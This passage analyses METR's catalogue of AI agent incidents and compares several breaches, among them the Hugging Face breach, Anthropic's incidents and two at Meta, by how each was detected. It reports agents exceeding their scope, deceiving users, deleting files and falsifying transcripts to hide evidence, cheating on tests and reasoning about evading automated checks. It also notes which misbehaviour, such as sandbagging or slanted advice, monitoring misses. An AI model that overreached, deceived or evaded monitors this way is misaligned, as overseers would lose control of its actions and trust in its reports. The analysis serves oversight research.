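METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents, many of them smaller cases, in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and scores each one for overreach and deception. METR (2026) defines overreach as how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, which includes acquiring or using resources that weren't meant for it. The deception score reflects the steps an agent took to avoid detection or hide evidence. The two scores don't separate actions from words, because an agent can deceive without saying anything, for example by deleting a file to hide its tracks.

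In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But METR found no case in which an agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs. It concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of these cases if someone had applied it.

This is good news for overseers who keep reliable logs, but we can't tell from the collection how often agents behave this way. Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own tests, and METR chose the ones it found most interesting from a larger number of cheating attempts. Another 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its models, 13 of them about Mythos Preview alone, so a company that publishes less will look better. The scores are also somewhat uncertain, because METR used Opus 4.7 to grade the incidents within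 each tier of severity, and seven of the incidents come from Anthropic's document about Opus 4.7.

METR doesn't mention the Hugging Face breach when describing its sources. If the collection included it, the conclusion about logs might need qualifying, because agents in that incident put false results into their transcripts.

### The incidents compared

| Incident | What raised the first alarm | What the agents' words showed | What people missed | Time to discovery |
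|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Cloud firewall | The paper gives none of its reasoning | The team first suspected an ordinary security fault | Unknown |
| Hugging Face breach, as seen by Hugging Face | AI review of security telemetry | Hugging Face had no access to the reasoning | Which company's agents were responsible | About two days |
| The same breach, as seen by OpenAI | Staff saw the message board in May, but only the identity alert of July 19 led OpenAI to stop the runs | Agents wrote openly about cheating and about exceeding their scope | The May sighting, the June 27 alert and the wider meaning of the July outage | Nearly eight weeks from the first sighting to the July 19 alert, which came eight days after the breach began |
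| Anthropic's three incidents | None, until a search of old transcripts | All three models considered whether their targets were real | Transcripts and network logs that nobody had reviewed closely enough | At least 12 weeks for the earliest |
| Meta, March | A security alert of unknown origin | The agent gave wrong advice | Nobody tested the advice before using it | The exposure lasted almost two hours |
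| Meta, August | Unclear | Unclear | The test environment had internet access | Unclear |

The table contains only incidents that somebody discovered and a company or journalist made public, so counting its rows can't show whether network and account records catch most misbehaving agents. Firewalls and identity systems are good at detecting agents that try to reach outside networks or get new accounts, so those incidents are more likely to appear. These systems don't detect an agent that slants a recommendation or deliberately does badly on a test, so the absence of such cases from the table is not evidence that they are rare.

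Most of these agents also did little to hide from people. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues found frequent reasoning about evading automated checks but only rare and weak reasoning about evading humans. A more careful agent might have gone unnoticed. Similarly, METR found that no agent had erased its logs, but an agent that did so successfully would have been much less likely to enter the collection. METR warns that companies may have missed, or chosen not to report, much more severe incidents.

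Anthropic's three incidents would have been missing too if OpenAI's disclosure hadn't prompted a search. They involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A company that has never run such a search has little basis for saying its own agents haven't misbehaved.
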